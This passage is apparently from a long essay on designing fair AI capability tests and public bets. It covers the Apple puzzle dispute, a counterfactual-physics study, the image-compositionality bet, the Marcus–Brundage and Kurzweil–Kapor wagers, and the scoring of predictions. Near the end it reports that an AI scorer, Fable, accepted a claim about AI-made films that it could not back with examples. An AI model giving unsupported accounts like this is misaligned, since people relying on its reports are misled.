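| Disks | Moves | Solved at 99% per move | Solved at 99.9% per move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 10 | 1,023 | less than 0.01% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically never | 2% |

The score collapses in both columns, although the model's ability to choose a move stays the same. A person copying out a thousand moves would also make mistakes. Such mistakes don't explain why the models also produced less reasoning, so the Apple team may have found something beyond them, but the collapse alone isn't evidence of it.

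Another objection, a decisive one, was that some of the river puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs can't cross in a three-seat boat under the puzzle's rules. The Apple team scored the models on them anyway, so even a model that identified a puzzle as unsolvable would have failed.

Lawsen and Claude Opus also asked models for a short program that would print the moves for Tower of Hanoi, and the models succeeded at sizes where they had previously failed. VentureBeat says that this eliminated the collapse, but the result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the program is a few lines long and appears in many textbooks. A model could recite it without working out any moves. Writing out the moves and writing the program are different tests, and the two sides had never agreed which one measured understanding.

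VentureBeat's reporter asked the Apple researchers why they hadn't tested people on the same puzzles, and had received no answer when the article appeared. A protocol could have settled several of these objections before anyone ran a model:

| Objection | What the parties could have agreed | Would it have settled the matter? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The answer is too long to write | Use only sizes whose full solution takes up less than half the output limit | Yes |
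| The puzzle has no solution | Have an ordinary search program solve every puzzle first | Yes |
| People would fail too | Test people at the same sizes, with comparable notes | Yes, once they agree which people |
| One slip ruins a long answer | Also score single moves from random positions | Mostly |
| The model knows the method but can't list the moves | Decide whether a program counts | Only for scoring |
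| Pattern matching isn't reasoning | Specify a result that would distinguish them | No, unless both sides accept one |

Most people were arguing about the last objection, which better puzzles can't resolve. The other objections concern ordinary test design. The exchange also covered only models from the first half of 2025, and neither paper specified what a later model would have to do to change the paper's conclusion.

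### Physics that isn't true

A model has read so much physics that a correct answer to an ordinary physics question could be a memory. Dong Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, therefore gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro observations from worlds with different laws. The test, from July 2026, used three worlds:

- **F = mv.** Force determines speed instead of acceleration. A block stops the instant you stop pushing it, and a stone takes twice as long to fall twice as far.
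- **Aristotle's mechanics.** Heavier things fall faster, and each substance has a direction in which it naturally moves. This theory isn't new to the models, but they have mostly read that it is wrong.
- **Decay World.** Every quantity one can measure directly falls by 1% per second, whether it is the swing of a spring, the temperature of sealed water or the spin of a top.

The models read ten or twelve observations in everyday language, without seeing the laws, and had to work out rules that explained them all. They then restated the rules in a form that others could apply, used them to predict new situations, and reviewed their own work for errors. Each stage ran in a new session that received only the final text of earlier stages. To pass a trial, a model had to succeed at the first three stages and get every prediction right. In the first two worlds, its rules also had to be well organized.

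Zhang fixed the prompts, the expected answers and the pass criteria before each round, with a numerical range for each quantitative prediction. Zhang saved these in one file per world, along with the file's hash, and an automatic check rejected later changes. This is more than most researchers do, but a repository's owner can rewrite its history, so depositing a copy of the hash with an outside registry would give stronger proof of the date. For the first two worlds, the main results come from a second locked round. Before that round, Zhang added a paragraph to the prompt asking for the smallest possible set of rules, and the pass rates rose.

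| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F = mv | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Aristotle | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Decay World | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

In the F = mv world, GPT-5.5 found the right rules and made the right predictions in all five trials, but failed three because its rules were badly organized. If organization hadn't counted, the models would have passed nine of the 15 trials instead of six. Gemini failed mostly because it reverted to real physics. In Decay World, the models made 60 numerical predictions and never got the direction of change wrong, but 23 had the wrong size, typically because a model had reasoned from energy, which the observations don't mention. The models also reviewed their work poorly, reporting no errors in 22 of the 30 trials that had one in the first three stages.

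Some of the criteria are questionable. In Aristotle's world, the models had to say that a feather in an airless chamber is impossible, although none of the twelve observations concerns empty space. Claude failed this question in a trial where its rules had passed. The rules also couldn't contain certain words, so a model that wrote "there is no acceleration" would fail. In Decay World's answer key, a marble's orbit shrinks from 1 meter to 0.55 meters in a minute. A solver who treats the loss as a brake on the marble's motion and otherwise uses ordinary gravity gets about 0.30 meters. The key is defensible because the instructions rule out outside physics, but the observations give no numbers for orbits. It would help to know how many physicists arrive at 0.55. At most 15 of the 23 errors can come from this question, so at least eight came from others.

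The answers were also hard to judge. Two LLMs marked them, and in all three worlds they disagreed often enough to trigger a human review. In the first reviewed rounds, when the two judges disagreed about an answer's content, the human reviewer agreed with the Claude judge in 10 of 12 cases for F = mv but only 3 of 17 for Aristotle.

Five trials per model are too few to rank the models. GPT-5.5 beat Claude by four passes to two in Aristotle's world, but two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a third of the time. A model that passes 45% of the time would still fail all five trials about once in 20. Zhang acknowledges this limitation and calls the results descriptive. More trials would improve the estimates for these three worlds, but each trial repeats the same observations and questions, so learning about invented physics in general would require building more worlds.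 The study does show that these models can sometimes work out and apply an unfamiliar law, which counts against the skeptical claim that they never can, but they don't do so reliably, at least under Zhang's criteria.

### Rules for a fresh test

A human baseline on the same items would have helped in most of these disputes. If a model's score drops by 15 points on the new questions and people's scores drop by 12, most of the model's drop is due to the new questions being harder. If people's scores don't drop at all, as in Shankar and colleagues' study, the skeptic has a real difference to explain. The parties should agree on who takes the test, how long they have and whether they can take notes.

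Someone should also check the difficulty and the answers before any model sees the questions. A second person can solve every written question without seeing the answer, as was done for GSM1k, and a program can solve every generated puzzle. If the parties choose questions by a measure of difficulty, they should measure it again with new people, or they may repeat the ImageNet mistake.

Question writers shouldn't choose questions on the basis that models fail them. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) tested this kind of selection on the rebuilt ImageNet images, using a procedure fixed before any model ran. Models that had played no part in the selection scored 72% on all the images but only 23% on those selected by one of the stricter rules. They scored 45% on the selected images whose labels passed a check, so much of the apparent difficulty came from wrong labels.

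The last rule is to finalize the generator before choosing the model, so that neither side can adjust it to the model's weaknesses or strengths. The generator may be a program, a set of templates or instructions for human writers. An LLM is a riskier choice because LLMs can write questions that favor themselves. Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown (2025) found this in *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval*, where they had LLMs write questions for one another about what short programs would print. The tested model and its close relatives should therefore not write the test.

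For the containment test, the parties could write a program that generates questions by combining objects, containers and situations. They would publish only its hash, because a developer who had the program could train a model on a million of its questions. They would then name the model and take the program's random starting number from a public lottery draw on an agreed date. If a model scores around 90%, chance alone could produce an eight-point gap between its scores on 100 old and 100 new questions, but would seldom produce a gap of more than about four points with 400 of each.

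## Resolution criteria, judges and public bets

Even with good test questions, the parties can disagree about whether an answer is right. People who bet on AI have to settle in writing beforehand how answers will be judged. Several have done so publicly, with tests ranging from five pictures to 24 hours of interviews.

### The bet on five pictures

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander wrote about DALL-E 2, OpenAI's new image generator, which drew attractive pictures but often attached details to the wrong object. He expected a slightly better language model to solve most such problems, probably within months. A commenter, Vitor, thought DALL-E 2 made these errors because it lacked an internal model of the world. He called the problem "AI-complete", meaning that nobody could solve it without solving AI as a whole, and offered to bet.

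Alexander, in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, reprints the terms. On June 1, 2025, the best image model available to them, with Alexander deciding which that was, would make ten images for each of five prompts:

1. Stained glass: a woman in a library, and on her shoulder a raven with a key in its mouth
2. Oil painting: a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
3. Digital art: a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
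4. 3D render: an astronaut in space holding a fox that is wearing lipstick
5. Pixel art: a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten images was right in every detail. The loser would pay $100, and the pseudonymous writer Gwern would settle any disagreement.

These terms cover the test, the threshold, the date and the judge, which is good for a deal made in a comment section. They don't include an agreed interpretation of the result. Vitor had said that the task required an internal world model, but nobody wrote down whether a win for Alexander would mean that the image model had one or that the task had never required one.

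Three months later Alexander announced that he had already won. He thought Google's new generator, Imagen, had got the cat, the llama and the basketball right. Many readers disagreed, so Edwin Chen, whose company Surge AI sells human evaluations of AI output, had ten raters look at each image. Nine of the ten accepted the best cat picture. They split five to five over the best llama, because some thought the object near its tail looked like a globe. None of them saw a farmer in any of the basketball pictures, and most of the balls looked orange. Alexander withdrew his claim, which was also premature under the bet's terms because they set the test for June 1, 2025.

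The tie over the llama exposed a gap in the terms: the bettors required every detail to be right but didn't specify how many people had to agree that it was. They could have broken each prompt into yes-or-no questions (Is there a bell? Is it on the tail?) and required, say, seven of ten raters to answer yes to all of them. Surge AI also tried a stricter method, in which raters saw only the picture and guessed the prompt. In the guesses it published, nobody mentioned lipstick on the fox, a bell on the llama's tail or a cathedral. Such guesses are a useful check because people who know there should be a bell tend to find one, but raters may also leave out a small detail that is in the picture.

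| Date | Model | Prompts passed | Scored by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2022 | Best available | 0 | The bettor himself |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3, corrected to 1 | The bettor, then outside raters |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Outside raters |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | The bettor himself |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | The bettor, then the agreed judge |

In Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022), users of the forecasting site gave a 90% chance that a model would satisfy Chen by the end of 2023. He credited DALL-E 3 with only two prompts. The forecasters had to predict how strict Chen would be as well as how good the models would get, and he wasn't the judge the bettors had named. In December 2024 Alexander counted three prompts for Imagen 3, but he couldn't reach Chen to confirm it and decided to wait.

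On June 1, 2025, GPT-4o got all five prompts right on the first attempt. Gwern agreed, though he had to allow for the picture's overall yellow tint to count the basketball as red.

Vitor conceded but, according to Alexander in *Open Thread 390*, objected that Alexander had changed the terms to suit the models' limitations and had published, withdrawn and renewed his victory claim, all without consulting him. Alexander admitted this and apologized. The change was presumably to use robots instead of people, whom some generators refused to draw in 2022. Alexander had written in his victory post that "we agreed" to it. The change didn't affect the outcome, because later models could draw people, but a written rule that both sides must approve any change would have prevented the dispute.

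### What ten tries measure

Alexander needed only one good image in ten. Let *p* be the chance that a single image is right in every detail. A model fails a prompt only if all ten images are wrong, so its chance of passing the prompt is

q = 1 − (1 − p)^10

and its chance of passing at least three of the five is

10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵

If *p* is 10%, then *q* is about 65% and the model wins the bet about 77% of the time. The last column below gives its chances of winning if only the first image for each prompt had counted.

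| Chance that one image is right | Wins with ten tries per prompt | Wins with one try per prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 5% | less than 0.01% |
| 5% | 32% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 77% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 99% | 6% |
| 50% | practically always | 50% |

These figures assume that the images are independent and the prompts equally hard, but neither is quite true. In January 2024 none of DALL-E 3's llamas had the bell on its tail, while the model had no trouble with the cat. When a model makes the same mistake every time, extra tries help less than the table suggests.

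The rule suited Alexander's claim better than Vitor's. One success in ten is enough to show that a model can produce such a scene. But Vitor's complaint was that models don't grasp what a sentence means, and a model without that grasp can still succeed by luck. Suppose it draws an astronaut holding a fox and puts the lipstick on one of them at random, with equal odds. There is a 99.9% chance that at least one of ten pictures will have the lipstick in the right place. One of Surge AI's raters noticed a similar pattern in DALL-E 2, with lipstick on the fox in some pictures and on the astronaut in others. A better test of Vitor's claim would have used the Winograd trick of changing one detail, asking for the fox in lipstick and then for the astronaut in lipstick. It would have counted only the first image for each prompt.

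GPT-4o did much better than the rule required. A model that gets such pictures right half the time would get all five right on the first try only 1 time in 32. So the lenient rule didn't affect the outcome, but we know this only because Alexander reported more than the terms required.

### Published prompts and new ones

Gary Marcus accepted that Alexander had won but denied that it meant much. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, he objects to the opening sentence of the victory post, which describes the bet as being about whether AI would "master image compositionality". Compositionality here means building a whole correctly from its parts and the relations between them. The 2022 terms include five prompts but no reference to mastery. Marcus adds that the prompts had been public for three years, so they could have entered the training data, and that developers can always create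 extra data to fix a known failure.

He also tried new prompts on GPT-4o. In one, he asked for five characters on a stage: a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey, and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. The model failed all four times. In the first attempt, the person had both arms, the bear had two heads, and the bicycle had a wheel.

Alexander replied that anyone could show that GPT-4o also handled other prompts about as difficult as the old ones, and he pointed to an example. Marcus's own essay contains another, in which GPT-4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. That scene is similar to Alexander's five but not one of them, so contamination probably doesn't explain the whole result. The stage scene was also new, but it was much harder, with five characters and at least as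 many oddities to keep apart, so the failure can't show that the old prompts were easy because they were old.

The two men disagreed less about the facts than the titles of their pieces suggest. Alexander had already published an example of the model failing to draw what he asked for, which was a fox in lipstick with a basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a specific headline, and a raven on its shoulder holding a key. He compared the model to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, and admitted that he couldn't prove it. Researchers could test the human half of that comparison by reading such prompts aloud once and asking people to list every detail. Testing the models on 50 new prompts matched to the original five and 50 with twice as many details, with one image per prompt, would separate contamination from difficulty, which a handful of pictures picked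 by each side can't do. Marcus ended by proposing a new bet on whether failures of this kind will still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Marcus had already made a bigger bet on December 30, 2024, with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Under the terms they gave in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if AI systems can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Unlike Alexander and Vitor, they also agreed on what a result would imply. Both would take eight successes as strong evidence that AI had become general.

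The idea goes back to a bet Marcus offered Elon Musk on a list of tasks that already included the proof task below (Marcus and Wadhwa, 2022). Supporters raised the pool to $500,000, and Musk didn't respond.

The table starts with the tasks that are easiest to check.

| Task (shortened) | How a judge could check it | Status in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turn published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can verify | A computer checks the proof; a mathematician checks that it proves the right theorem | Probably close |
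| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description | Tests can find bugs but can't prove that there are none | Close on size, doubtful on reliability |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Give it unreleased games | Good results on some games |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Look up every case; lawyers judge the rest | Unclear |
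| Write brief biographies and obituaries without invented facts, at *New York Times* quality | Check every fact; editors judge the rest | Unclear |
| Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Compare with several careful readers | Perhaps done |
| Watch a new movie, follow the plot and know when to laugh | Compare with an audience | Unclear |
| Write Pulitzer-caliber books, fiction and non-fiction | Taste | Probably not done |
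| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | Taste | Probably not done |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber discoveries | Taste and time | Open to dispute |

The evidence for the last column is patchy and seldom comes from tests that follow the bet's exact terms. In *2025 in AI predictions*, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor thought that AI could perhaps pass the reading task by the end of 2025 but could not do four of the ten. The newsletter Planned Obsolescence (2026) reports that by August 2026 AI agents had found formally verified proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions in mathematics. This is related to the proof task, but that task requires translating someone else's proof rather than finding one. The newsletter also mentions in passing that AI agents still write poorly, which counts against Brundage on at least two tasks.

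Planned Obsolescence reports that Anthropic's Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours of play, but the game is old and has many guides online. ARC-AGI-3 is closer to what the bet describes because its games are unfamiliar and come without instructions. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of it with one of the two harnesses, but those games are small, and the bet covers "almost any" new game.

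The result of the coding task depends on how "reliably" is defined. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, from early 2026, describes agents that had written imperfect versions of a web browser and a C compiler, which would take people weeks or months. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will succeed half the time on some easily checked software tasks that would take a person years. At a 90% success rate, it predicts that the limit will be tasks that would take a person hours or days.

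The three prize tasks are Brundage's main difficulty. Even if AI does the other seven, he can't win unless it also produces at least one prize-caliber book, screenplay or discovery. The result may therefore depend on the judges' taste, however carefully they check the proofs and code. If the other seven tasks were certain, he would still need about a 55% chance on each prize task, treating them as independent, to have a 91% chance of winning.

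That 91% is the break-even point for someone who risks $20,000 to win $2,000 (20,000 / 22,000). By accepting, Marcus showed only that he thought Brundage's chances were lower than that, and the announcement warns readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds. The odds are also weaker evidence about Brundage's beliefs because, according to a footnote, each man will donate his full sum whoever wins, and the winner only gets to choose a charity he likes for his own donation. Forecasters have favored Marcus, giving him an 83% chance in a January 2025 copy of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* and 85.5% in November 2025 in Metaculus' *Gary Marcus's AI Forecasts*.

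The two men will choose the judges together. The judges may consult anyone, take months, and decide how general the winning systems are. They should count a task as done if it was feasible at modest cost, for example with $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody did it. This protects Brundage from losing over a task with no commercial value, but the judges may have to decide whether AI could have done something nobody tried. They could commission a demonstration, though the terms don't say who would pay for it.

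The bettors soon amended the proof task, after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns with Ernest Davis, who had framed it. An "arbitrary" proof could rely on whole areas of mathematics that nobody has yet written out for a computer, and a system might fail for that reason alone. The test will now use 20 papers from different areas. These may cite only results that are in existing formal libraries, or that a reader can trace back to those libraries within N additional pages. The bettors left N to be announced.

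To pass, the system must get all 20 right. A system that handles 95% of such papers would pass only 36% of the time, and one that handles 99% would pass 82% of the time. Unlike Alexander's rule, which could let a weak system through, this one can fail a very good system because of a single bad paper. A threshold of 18 out of 20 would pass the 95% system 92% of the time and a 70% system less than 4% of the time.

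### The Turing test in two hours or five minutes

A much older bet runs until the end of 2029. The inventor Ray Kurzweil says a computer will have passed the Turing test by then, and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor says none will. Turing left most of the details of his test open, so *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out rules.

Three judges each interview four candidates by text, one computer and three people, for two hours apiece. That makes 24 hours of interviews in each trial. Afterward every judge does two things:

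- *Classify.* The judge labels each candidate human or machine. The computer must fool at least two of the three judges.
- *Rank.* The judge ranks the four candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

The computer has to pass both parts. A committee of three appoints the judges and writes the detailed procedures. Each bettor takes one seat or names someone to take it, and those two members choose the third. The bettors may change the general rules only if they find the rules inconsistent, unfair, impossible to carry out or contrary to Turing's intent. This is sensible for a 27-year bet, since nobody in 2002 could foresee every loophole.

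The remaining ambiguity in the rules is how many trials the computer must pass in a session, which has at least three. Suppose each judge independently has a 25% chance of mistaking the computer for a person. If we ignore the ranking, the computer fools at least two of the three judges in about 16% of trials. It then has a 40% chance of passing at least one trial in three, but only a 0.4% chance of passing all three. The rules also let people call for extra sessions before 2029 if they pay for them, which would give computers more attempts.

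Scientists have meanwhile run a far shorter test. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had people chat with a human and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes and then say which was the human. They first tried out five prompts and seven models, picked the ones that did best, and preregistered their hypotheses for two groups of new participants. Across 1,023 games, interrogators chose these systems over the real person at the following rates:

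| System | Chosen as the human |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5, told to act like a laid-back 19-year-old | 73% |
| GPT-4.5 without that persona | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with the persona | 56% |
| GPT-4o without the persona | 21% |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |

ELIZA was in the study as a check. If interrogators had merely been guessing, they would have chosen it about half the time too.

GPT-4.5 passed by Jones and Bergen's criterion, but a typical game lasted only eight messages, and most interrogators made small talk. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. Not knowing things even helped, since interrogators who took ignorance as a sign of humanity were among the most accurate. The persona prompt told the model not to pretend to broad knowledge. Jones and Bergen call this a test of humanlikeness and don't claim it measures intelligence directly. They say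 longer tests might be more exacting.

There is some evidence that they would be. *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) tested one small model, Llama 3.2 1B, under two sets of rules. In two-minute conversations with a single partner, 18 of 41 people (44%) recognized the model when it used a humanlike persona. In five-minute conversations with the model and a person side by side, 22 of 31 people (71%) did. The second version also included a quiz on the instructions and a bonus for a correct answer, so we can't tell how much the extra time contributed. The first percentage is also hard to interpret because every partner in the short test was an AI, so a person who assumed every partner was human would always be wrong.

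Rahimov and colleagues also cite an experiment without a time limit in which people identified GPT-4 Turbo as the machine 97% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo is older than GPT-4.5, so these studies don't show how a current system would do after two hours with an attentive judge. In *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, Barnett (2020) asked Metaculus users whether an AI will pass under the Kurzweil–Kapor rules, and in October 2025 they gave it an 85% chance. But Kurzweil can't collect on the five-minute result. The bettors fixed the two-hour requirement in 2002, so Kapor isn't changing the terms if he insists on it.

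### When a bettor is also the grader

The economist Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT his labor economics midterm and graded it a D. In January 2023, he made a bet about future exams with Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI. Under the terms in Caplan's *AI Bet!*, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice by January 30, 2029, with one attempt at each. If the AI gets an A on at least five, Caplan owes Barnett $500. Otherwise, Barnett owes him the same amount.

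Using the latest exams provides fresh questions with little extra work, since Caplan has to write them for his students anyway. Allowing only one attempt is also a good rule, but it is demanding here, because an AI that earns an A on 80% of his exams would win only 66% of the time.

Unfortunately, Caplan also does the grading. He knows which exam is the AI's, and that giving it a B might save him $500. Barnett can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok, who can throw out an exam and replace it with an older one but can't change the grade. It would be easy to improve on this by having an assistant mix the AI's answers in with the students', so that Caplan didn't know whose exam he was grading.

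In this case the conflict of interest did little harm. GPT-4 came out about two months after the bet, and a reader ran the midterm through it. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan gave it 73 out of 100, where 60 was enough for an A. Barnett graded the model himself in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, trying to be as picky as Caplan, and also gave it an A. Caplan stood to lose money if AI earned A's and Barnett stood to gain, so their agreement is stronger evidence than either grade alone.

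Caplan wondered whether his blog post about the first exam had got into the training data, but knowledgeable friends told him it had not. He then changed his mind, almost six years before the deadline, and wrote that relying on base rates, the usual record of overhyped technologies, had failed him. He didn't concede, because he still gave himself a 10–15% chance of winning by luck, which is about the chance he would have if AI got an A on nine exams in ten.

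The marks also suggest a pattern that a skeptic might have predicted, in which GPT-4 does better at recall than at reasoning. It got full marks on both questions about what a named author, such as Krugman, had argued. It got 3 out of 10 on whether licensing mechanics would raise their wages, a basic supply-and-demand problem, and 4 out of 10 on how flaws in the credit market affect the decision to stay in school. The bet combines the two abilities in one score. But the pattern comes from a few questions chosen after seeing the grades, and GPT-4 did well on the two longer problems, which also needed economic reasoning. Someone who believes in the pattern could test this by labeling the "recall" and "reasoning" questions on the 2029 exams before the AI answers them.

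### Who scores a year's predictions

Many forecasters publish a list of predictions in January and grade it themselves in December, without placing any bets. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus sorted his predictions into high, medium and low confidence. A year later, he counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence ones as correct.

Most of that count is probably fair, but the list was not very risky. Three of the 17 predictions were that unreliability, hallucinations and reasoning errors would "continue to haunt" generative AI, and it's hard to imagine a 2025 in which Marcus would have had to mark any of them wrong. Others were also safe, such as the prediction that copyright lawsuits would continue all year. He gave no percentages either. If high confidence meant about 94%, he should have expected to get 16 of 17 right, and if it meant 99%, he did slightly worse than he expected. To show that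 he knew more than other people, he would need to compare his probabilities with theirs from the same week in January.

Marcus judged most of his predictions for 2024 correct, but wrote in the same post that he had been "flat out wrong" about investors. One of his clearest predictions for 2025 was that no single system would do more than four of the Brundage tasks by the end of the year. He marked it correct, adding that perhaps no system had done any. Taylor, who was not a party to the bet, did too.

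Taylor's yearly review covers both camps. Of the twelve predictions about 2025 she evaluated, one was correct, one was partly correct, and ten were false or probably false. Nine of those ten overestimated AI. She warns that this is a convenience sample, and that people who make striking short-term predictions tend to expect striking progress. A skeptic who predicts that nothing dramatic will happen within a year starts with an advantage.

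The tenth was her own. In 2023 she had chosen a prompt that models failed, which asked for 20 words with certain repetitions. She predicted that models might solve that exact prompt by 2025 but would probably still fail something similar that people find easy. This was Marcus's point about published prompts, made as a prediction. She marked her prediction false and wrote that she had underestimated progress, especially from reasoning models.

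An outside scorer still has to interpret the predictions. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months. Taylor marked this "false in the relevant sense", because she doesn't consider the number of lines a relevant measure. She may well be right that lines of code mean little, but Amodei could reply that his prediction was about lines. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. It didn't happen, but 60% forecasts should fail four times in ten, so marking each one true or false is a poor way to grade them.

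Planned Obsolescence handled probabilities better. In January 2026 its author chose five areas and named two tasks in each, giving AI about an 80% chance of completing one by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of completing the other. If those estimates were right, AI should complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. By August 13, AI had completed two of the easier tasks, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and had probably completed a third, making a simple visual novel. It had arguably completed only one of the harder tasks, the mathematics paper.

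Two AI models, Fable and OpenAI's Sol, did much of the scoring. They disagreed about one of the easier tasks, organizing a child's birthday party for about 20 guests. Fable judged that an AI had probably done this somewhere without anyone documenting it, while Sol judged that it probably hadn't happened. The author leaned toward Sol and called the result unclear. Fable also accepted at first that AI could make a coherent four-minute film from a single paragraph, but when the author asked for specific examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around. People who use AI to score predictions should therefore require it to produce an example that others can inspect, and count the prediction as unfulfilled if it can't.

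They should also ask for an opinion that doesn't build on an earlier estimate. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that actual progress was moving at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, its scenario of very fast progress. A reader later posted an estimate of 70% from GPT-5.4 Pro, but the model's output described that figure as an upward revision of the group's 65%, so the two estimates were not independent.

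In January the author predicted that AI would write, from scratch, a mathematics paper good enough for a top journal or conference. By August AI agents had found publishable results, but several people doubted that the agents could explain the results well enough to write the paper. The author had been thinking mainly of the mathematics and counted the prediction as fulfilled in spirit. Specifying in the prediction whether a person could help with the writing would have settled the question.

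The author also points out that tasks that are easy to specify are disproportionately easy for AI. Developers can train a model on anything that a computer can check, so criteria that make a bet easy to judge also make the task easier to train for. In the Marcus–Brundage bet, a computer can check at least part of the work on proofs and code, and AI is probably close on proofs and has come a long way on code. But AI may also already manage the novel-reading task, which needs human judges. Still, a skeptic who bets only on tasks with clear criteria may well be choosing ones that AI will learn early, and a proponent who wins such a bet shouldn't assume equally fast progress on tasks that are harder to specify.

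## Predictions tied to scale or to changes in training

A bet with a deadline, like Kurzweil's for 2029, covers any changes developers make before then. That suits a disagreement about how fast AI will progress, but many disagreements about understanding concern why models fail. One person may think a model fails because it is too small, while another thinks it fails because it has learned only from text. They can test these explanations with conditional predictions that failure F will persist (or disappear) if developers enlarge the model or train it in way T.

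Suppose a model does badly on the containment test. Three explanations lead to different predictions:

| Why the model fails | Larger model, same training | Same size, extra training to reason step by step | Same size, extra training on video |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It is too small | Improves | Little change | Little change |
| It answers without working the problem out | Little change | Improves | Little change |
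| Text doesn't teach how objects behave | Little change | Little change | Improves |

A prediction that specifies only a date can't distinguish between these explanations, because developers will probably have made all three changes by then. Registering a prediction that the next model will fail has the same limitation, since the next model usually differs from the last in several ways.

A prediction that depends on a condition may never be tested, because nobody may ever meet the condition. Outsiders can't afford to train a large model, and developers seldom change one thing at a time. Outsiders therefore rely mostly on model families, which are models of several sizes that one developer has trained in much the same way.

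### Marcus's prompts for GPT-2

In January 2020 Gary Marcus published a list of easy prompts that GPT-2 completed badly. It gave five as the total of two trophies plus one, counted 24 cookies on four plates that held one each, and said that someone who grew up in Mykonos spoke fluent Creole. Marcus described GPT-2 as a huge experiment on the idea that a learner can start as a blank slate and learn everything from data. He thought the experiment had so far failed and that researchers should consider investing in other approaches.

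Marcus drew this conclusion about the cause from a model of one size. Alexander, in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, objected that GPT-2 had about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and GPT-3 about 100 billion. He roughly guessed that the brain has the equivalent of 100 trillion, though he called the guess irresponsible. If performance improves with each increase, failures in small models are weak evidence about how much larger ones will perform.

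Alexander wrote *My Bet* in June 2022 to explain why he had accepted the image bet with Vitor. In it, he gave nine of Marcus's GPT-2 prompts to the latest version of GPT-3. He kept Marcus's wording and also tried a similar example for each, in case OpenAI had fixed the published ones by hand. The model got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly its answers are marked. He then tried six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed in an August 2020 article by Marcus and Ernest Davis. In one, a thirsty person drinks cranberry juice with a teaspoon of grape juice in it, and the original GPT-3 had continued, "You are now dead." The newer version had the person take a sip to find out how it tasted. Alexander gave the newer version 4.5 out of 6 on the full set.

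From this record Alexander made a conditional prediction: if OpenAI released a new image generator that was "a lot bigger but otherwise basically no different", it would solve DALL-E 2's problems. The full title of his post, "My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs", gives size as the cause. But his retests didn't isolate size. Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, identifies the newer model as InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on people's ratings of its answers. Alexander thought it was also bigger, but even if it was, the improvement on the six later prompts could have come from the extra training.

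Marcus's main reply was that the particular strings don't matter. He and Davis had used them to illustrate general weaknesses, including in physical, social and practical reasoning, and he saw "zero qualitative change" in those weaknesses. Davis's own rerun had found much less improvement, and he added that Alexander had retested only the old model's failures.

Marcus is right that a general weakness can remain after every listed example of it is fixed. Alexander partly agreed, noting that someone could repair ELIZA's flaws one by one without making it intelligent. But a claim about a general weakness still needs a measure, such as the failure rate on new questions of a stated kind. Marcus instead offered to bet that if GPT-4 had basically the same architecture with more data, he and Davis would find "lots of examples" of failures within a day. Alexander declined because he also expected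 them to succeed.

Marcus had suggested two better measures in passing when he wrote that GPT-4 might make fewer glaring errors per attempt and that it might take three paragraphs instead of one to trip it up. Either could have been expressed as a number, but would also have needed people's scores for comparison. Alexander put the questions to a five-year-old, who got 73%, while GPT-3 got 63%. Those percentages are consistent with scores out of his 15 prompts, which would put the child ahead by one and a half questions.

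### What counts as scaling

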